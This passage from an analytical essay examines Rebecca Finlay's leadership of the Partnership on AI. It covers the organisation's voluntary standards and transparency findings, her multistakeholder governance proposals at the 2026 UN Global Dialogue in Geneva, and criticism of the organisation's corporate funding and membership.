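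Who receives the information also matters. At a workshop in May 2026, the US standards agency NIST distinguished continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formally notifying a government body of an incident (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under an agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Keeping an unrepaired security flaw private is reasonable, since publishing it would help attackers. Companies have much less reason to keep quiet about a chatbot that gives users dangerous medical advice, but the agreement probably excludes most cases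 of that kind because it focuses narrowly on national security and public safety.

PAI tried a more public method with its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. By November 2024 the framework had eighteen signatories, including companies and media organisations. It gives responsibilities to those who build the tools, those who create content with them and the platforms that distribute it. They should tell audiences when content is synthetic, using visible labels and hidden signals such as watermarks, and should not use the technology to cause harm. Signatories also explain how they applied the framework to real situations, and PAI publishes their explanations as case studies. Finlay said that these both hold signatories to account and teach others.

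They are probably more useful for teaching. A signatory reporting on its own conduct has some freedom to choose a flattering example, and an organisation whose business is making deceptive videos will not sign.

Finlay called the approach sociotechnical because it combines technical standards with the responsibilities of people and institutions. Sexual images made without the subject's consent show why both are necessary. A watermark alone would do little for the victim, who is harmed even if every viewer knows the image is fake. Srikumar and colleagues describe how a developer can remove harmful material from training data, a hosting service can ban models built to produce such images, an application can detect them, and a social network can limit their spread.

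### Guidance that nobody has to follow

In the 2024 interview with Finlay, co-host Sam Ransbotham objected that large technology companies already have good commercial reasons not to make deepfakes, so PAI seemed to be working with the people most likely to behave well anyway.

Finlay said that PAI's work should not stop regulation and that it helps willing companies. She added that it gives civil society groups and academics a say in defining good practice, which companies might otherwise define alone, and helps policymakers learn enough about the technology to see where regulation would be useful. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU took much the same position when she endorsed the guidance in 2023, calling it a critical contribution while saying that updated regulation was urgently needed.

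This concedes most of Ransbotham's point. Finlay did not claim that the guidance would restrain a reckless company, and left that to governments. But her reply identifies a real use for voluntary standards, because a legislature that wants to require safety testing needs someone to have worked out what a good test involves. Ransbotham also assumed that well-behaved companies would do the right thing even without guidance, while the evidence suggests that they do only part of it.

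Pratt and Tanjaya found in 2025 that developers collected some information about the effects of their models after release but generally did not share it. They returned to the subject in the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, published in April 2026. They reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 developers, including Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined 19 activities grouped into four practices (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

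The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and moderate progress in supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. The other companies had made limited progress in reporting incidents. These ratings measure change since 2025, when Pratt and Tanjaya found little sharing, so even a company with "significant" progress may be far from full disclosure. Developers reported child sexual abuse material, but outsiders could not tell how common other misuse was. Some developers also voluntarily disclosed security incidents, but often overlooked wider harms to users and society.

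PAI depends on funding from some of the companies it assessed, which is a reason for caution, although the findings are not flattering to them. A bigger limitation is that the report deals with what developers publish about the effects of their models after release, so it cannot show whether they followed the guidance on testing before release. It also does not show that any company improved because of PAI.

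The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a harder test, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions about data, usage and monitoring and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Even so, PAI's guidance had covered usage and monitoring since 2023, so companies that took its advice on disclosure seriously should have been well prepared for those questions. Stanford HAI also found that documented AI incidents were increasing and that developers of frontier models rarely reported results on tests of responsible AI.

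Companies' safety practices have developed more than their disclosures. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described developers adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards during training, at release and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. PAI had recommended safeguards at the same stages two years earlier, though many others had too.

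Some of this is now law in California, where SB 53 has imposed duties on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models since January 2026, according to the slide presentation *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*. The presentation also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. All three duties have counterparts in PAI's guidance. Such a statute also applies to companies that would never have joined PAI, as Finlay's reply to Ransbotham requires. But PAI complained in April 2026 that recent legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to recipients in private. Rival developers and hospitals choosing an AI system can't learn from a confidential report, though a regulator may act on it.

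PAI has also turned to independent checking and published four papers on external assurance between February and May 2026. On 6 July, in an announcement by the Partnership on AI (2026), Finlay said the field of responsible AI did not lack principles: "What it lacks is proof". PAI plans an online Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their work and its effects, and an annual report that will independently assess the results. The public will not have access to the hub until spring 2027. PAI invites organisations to contribute, so those with the worst practices can decline. The annual report will be most useful if it covers them too.

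## Who should take part in governing AI

Throughout her time at PAI, Finlay has argued for multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, researchers and civil society all take part in making rules or setting standards. Since 2023 she has also argued that countries that build little AI need a say, and in July 2026 she made that case to the United Nations in Geneva.

### Four ways to make a rule

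A rule requiring companies to test chatbots for harm to children before releasing them could be made in several ways. Under industry self-regulation, the companies write the rule and check their own compliance. Under government regulation, a legislature or agency writes it and can punish companies that ignore it. Governments may also agree on the rule with one another, much as the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, made commitments on child safety in June 2026. Under multistakeholder governance, a children's charity and university researchers might help companies and officials draft it.

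These methods overlap, since a legislature can adopt a standard that a mixed group wrote. Supporters often cite the internet as a precedent. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript from Geneva, a panellist drew on more than 20 years of internet governance to recommend an inclusive process, human rights law as the common framework, and priorities based on the needs of the communities at highest risk.

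Finlay supports regulation, and in her Partnership on AI (PAI) post after the Bletchley summit she also welcomed governments' commitment to the G7 and the OECD, writing that "international norm setting matters". But she wanted governments to carry out their summit commitments with "substantive multistakeholder dialogue, oversight and rigor". On this view, governments make the commitments, and others help work out the details and check that governments keep them. She has said less about what should happen when the participants can't agree, which is the hardest problem for PAI itself.

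### The case for more voices

Finlay chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, but she wrote afterwards that such gatherings remind her of "who is not in the room". She called including civil society "the smart thing to do", largely for the sake of enforcement. With enough philanthropic money, she wrote, civil society organisations could make sure that governments supported public-interest research and that companies met their obligations on safe releases and outside oversight. Ministers and companies can both gain from announcing a commitment and then neglecting it, so it makes sense for somebody else to check that they keep it.

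People who live with a technology also notice problems that its developers miss. Latvia's delegate gave an example in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript whose wording may contain errors. People gathering data for a European multilingual model had to remove millions of articles that came from a coordinated disinformation network. Only about two million people speak Latvian, and a developer in California with no Latvian speakers on staff could easily train a model on such articles without noticing.

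In her 2024 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Finlay said that many workers outside the Global North (the richer industrialised countries) are consumers of technology developed there, and so must be part of the conversation about global governance. She was "really heartened" by efforts at the UN that September to include countries absent from the G7 and the new safety institutes. She mentioned the report by the UN secretary-general's High-Level Advisory Body on AI as a start on working out what global governance would require, but did not endorse particular recommendations.

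Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, told the Geneva session that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China together held about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. She also cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. She was concerned that whoever owns the computers also influences which risks get measured and in which languages.

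Wider participation changes the agenda. In more than 1,500 written submissions that the UN collected before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies. A government with few computers and no AI regulator may reasonably care more about getting both than about how to test a frontier model. Finlay wants these governments to take part and also wants more work on safety evidence, but their participation may make that work less of a priority.

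### The article of July 2026

Finlay's Tech Policy Press article came out on 1 July 2026, the day the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment. The Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

Finlay contrasted the Panel, which came from a resolution of all 193 UN member states, with the previous month's G7 summit, where heads of state had sat at a table with technology executives. In her view, the summit made the future of AI look like "a conversation between the powerful and the more powerful". She wanted policymakers and citizens everywhere to have an independent scientific foundation for deciding what responsible AI means.

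This contrast between the G7 and the Panel is too simple. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that France, the G7 host, involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions. The two bodies also have different jobs, since G7 leaders can commit their governments to act, while the Panel gathers evidence and has no such power. The Panel's forty experts are also a small group, and their independence from governments and companies doesn't make them representative of the people AI affects. It would be fairer to compare the G7 with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva the following week, where every government had an equal seat.

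Finlay compared AI with aviation. In 1944 governments established the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced differing national rules with one framework and, she wrote, contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. A senior EU data protection official made the same comparison in Geneva, saying that a flight from Kabul is subject to the same safety rules as one from New York.

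Aviation's accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of flights. Both are fairly easy to count, and a plane crash is hard to hide. But someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that AI was involved, and the company that runs the system usually doesn't disclose the number of applicants. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the Geneva session that AI has no shared system for reporting incidents and no guaranteed way for regulators in one country to learn lessons from another.

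Even the terms used in AI rules lack agreed meanings. Syed Ahmed of the technology services company Infosys described trying to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. This was difficult because "transparency" in one international standard meant that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant that a company must keep logs and other evidence, so a company could meet one requirement but not the other.

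Finlay acknowledges that the measurements are missing, writing that governing AI today is like regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or a shared definition of a car. Her aviation comparison is therefore best read as describing where she thinks AI governance should end up. It is weaker as evidence that AI governance can get there, because countries have less reason to cooperate on AI than on aviation. Every country with an airline gains when planes stop crashing, but a government that thinks it is winning an AI race may prefer to keep its lead.

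She also cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof over seven decades that nations can choose to share scientific infrastructure rather than compete. But CERN did not have to persuade private companies to hand over their most valuable machines. In AI, companies own many of the largest computing clusters and treat their best models as trade secrets. A shared public laboratory could still do useful work on testing methods, but it would depend on those companies for access to the models that most need testing.

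A more basic problem with both examples is that governments set up ICAO and CERN. The examples support Finlay's case for cooperation between countries, but do little for her case that charities, academics and workers should help make the rules. A sceptic could cite them to argue that states should govern AI by themselves.

### Three proposals

Finlay asked the Geneva meeting for three things. The first was to connect scientific assessments that had developed separately: the UK-funded report on AI safety, the Singapore Consensus (to which she had contributed), and a forthcoming report on AI safety from the Global South. The Panel would supply evidence, and the Dialogue would turn it into direction for policymakers. The second was to strengthen the institutes that evaluate AI, which already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and link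 them with the Panel. The third was infrastructure for open science.

Linking the evaluation institutes to the Panel is probably the most useful of these. A Panel member told the Geneva session that the Panel had found 40 governance models and ethical guidelines, which were rarely tested, and then only by the companies developing the AI. Public institutes with their own staff and computers could reduce the reliance on those companies' tests. A country too small to build such an institute could use the results if the tests covered its languages.

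Combining the reports is cheaper but has drawbacks that Finlay did not discuss. Separate groups of scientists can catch one another's mistakes, and a single agreed text tends to leave out whatever its contributors dispute. It would be better for the groups to share definitions and data but keep publishing separate reports, even when they disagree about what the data mean.

Finlay cited the human genome, climate models and protein structures as breakthroughs that came from open research, and wrote that "transparency doesn't slow progress". That is hard to establish from three successes. AI has advanced very quickly while much of the research is no longer done openly, as she complained in 2024. Her better argument is that openness makes progress verifiable, which would matter even if openness slowed it.

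All three proposals concern evidence, which takes time to gather. The same Panel member described a dilemma in which the technology has already changed by the time scientists have robust evidence of a harm. The proposals would also give workers and small countries better arguments but no power over decisions, so a government or company could still ignore them.

### Finlay in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. A member state and another participant co-led each thematic session. On the second day, Finlay and Bogantes co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

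In her opening speech she again made three requests, one of them new. She combined the scientific reports and the evaluation institutes into one request for a stronger independent evidence base. She extended the request for open science to include disclosure by private companies, with independent testing to interpret what they disclose. The new request was for a shared baseline of good practice, using existing human rights frameworks, against which the public could track progress. For the most severe risks and for vulnerable groups such as children, she called for precautionary action on the advice of independent experts. This partly addresses the problem that evidence arrives slowly, though she didn't name the precautions or say who would order them.

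Finlay also told the session that a safety standard "set by a few is not accountable, and it is not safe". Her claim about accountability is stronger than her claim about safety. A few specialists might write an excellent test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be unwise to publish every detail. But the test would lack legitimacy with people who had no part in it, and it would probably lack some knowledge of how the risk looks elsewhere.

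She also used the speech to promote PAI's Global AI Progress Hub. The hub fits her request for public tracking, but it was slightly awkward for a chair to recommend that the world measure progress and then promote her own organisation's product.

In closing, Finlay summarised what she had heard from the floor and said that multistakeholder participation was "a necessity for the legitimacy of our efforts". She called for easier visas, for participants to be equal partners from the start, and for work to continue between meetings. After Bletchley, she had praised the AI Fringe, a set of side events that 25 organisations ran for people outside the summit. Her closing remarks went further, since side events give participants little influence over what governments sign.

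The Dialogue's overall chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. It identified four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The table compares these areas with the proposals in Finlay's article.

| Finlay's proposal | Closest match in the four areas |
|---|---|
| Join up scientific assessments | Partial: more coherence among existing initiatives, without singling out scientific ones |
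| Strengthen evaluation institutes | Weak: more technical and institutional capacity in general |
| Build open science | Weak: knowledge-sharing and access to technologies |

Finlay got more of what she wanted on participation. The fourth area of agreement was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that international cooperation needs multistakeholder engagement. The summary also gave particular attention to protecting children. Its emphasis on gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power is unsurprising, given that governments had put capacity-building first.

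CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported more than 3,000 participants at the Dialogue, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reported 2,200 people from more than 100 countries. The Network's own meeting straight afterwards called for more openness about how the Dialogue's agenda is set, and asked what it would take to include affected communities in more than a symbolic way.

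The Dialogue's entry rules and location made it hard for some people to take part. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, people could not attend solely in a personal capacity, so a worker with a grievance but no organisation could not attend. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that discussions of AI governance are concentrated in Geneva, according to the ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. PAI, which held its own partner forum in Geneva the same week, admitted in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) that such gatherings, "including our own", often remain prohibitive for civil society and participants from the Global South. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027 in New York, where attending will not be much cheaper.

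### Who pays for the forum

The main objection to PAI's kind of governance is that companies that fund a forum can shape its conclusions, or stay until their critics give up and leave. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns of the broader danger of regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the industry at everyone else's expense.

Access Now's resignation from PAI on 13 October 2020 is the best-documented case. Two months later, PAI named Finlay, already a board member, acting executive director. In its resignation letter, after about a year as a member, Access Now described "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI's work could not be reconciled with that position.

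PAI had published educational material on facial recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use it. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported that Amazon and Microsoft, both PAI members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while other members, including the ACLU and Amnesty International, had led or supported bans. PAI did take a position on another technology, opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

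This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A forum that looks for positions its members can share will struggle to recommend banning a product that two of them sell. It can agree on more careful ways to use the product, which may be worthwhile, but an organisation that thinks the product should not exist gains nothing from that compromise.

Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said PAI decided case by case where it could have most impact, and cited companies' participation in a competition to detect deepfakes. She also said PAI's work on fairness had influenced how some companies dealt with it, but she declined to name them, which left outsiders little way to check the claim.

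Other critics went further. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared PAI with the research body that tobacco companies funded to study smoking, and quoted a judgement that non-profit members had no power and ended up "serving a legitimating function". *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) described PAI as part of a wider pattern in which supposedly independent work relies on corporate money as public funding shrinks. The tobacco comparison is harsh, because PAI has since published unflattering findings about its own funders' disclosures. The point about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because a company gains some respectability from belonging to the same organisation as the ACLU, whether or not it changes anything.

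PAI's standing reply is to cite its rules on untied donations, equal board seats and independent projects. A version of its governance page from before Facebook became Meta contains the same rules, so Finlay largely inherited this defence. The rules address direct interference but help less when staff avoid subjects because no agreement seems possible. The board, half of it from companies, must still approve the overall strategy and every new partner.

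The board's membership has changed more than the rules have. In 2021, all its company directors came from the technology companies that first funded PAI, and its outside non-profit directors all came from American institutions, according to the Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*. New directors in 2024 included Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and people from the ACLU and the Ford Foundation. Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers, joined in 2025. The new chair, Jatin Aythora of the BBC, is the first from outside the big technology companies. The previous chairs were Horvitz of Microsoft and, from October 2023, Holland of Apple. Aythora's vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab, and Prem Natarajan, who is now at Capital One but first joined the board from Amazon.

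The Partnership on AI's funding appears to have shifted sharply from companies toward philanthropy between 2024 and 2025. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) put corporate money at 80% of revenue and philanthropy at 14%, but a year later the split was nearly even, with 53% coming from companies. The 2024 report gives the same split of 80, 14 and 6% for spending, so one set of percentages may be a mistake. If the revenue percentages are right, companies gave about $7.2 million of the $9.0 million total in 2024, and they gave less in 2025 unless total revenue rose to about $13.6 million. In May 2026 PAI received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of American foundations (Partnership on AI, 2026).

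Foundations have their own priorities, and some of Humanity AI's founders are also partners of the Partnership on AI (PAI). But foundations don't sell AI systems, so they are less likely to object to a report that criticises one. In 2025 PAI also set up an advisory council of researchers to protect the independence and rigour of its work.

By July 2026 the Partnership on AI had more than 150 partners in over 20 countries, and newer ones include South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020, but none is on the partner list in the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list does not include reasons, and organisations can leave such bodies for ordinary ones such as lack of staff time. The ACLU has stayed while campaigning for laws that some of its fellow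 partners would dislike, so members can remain critics. Still, Finlay considers participation essential to legitimacy, and new partners from other fields do not obviously replace three prominent human and digital rights groups.
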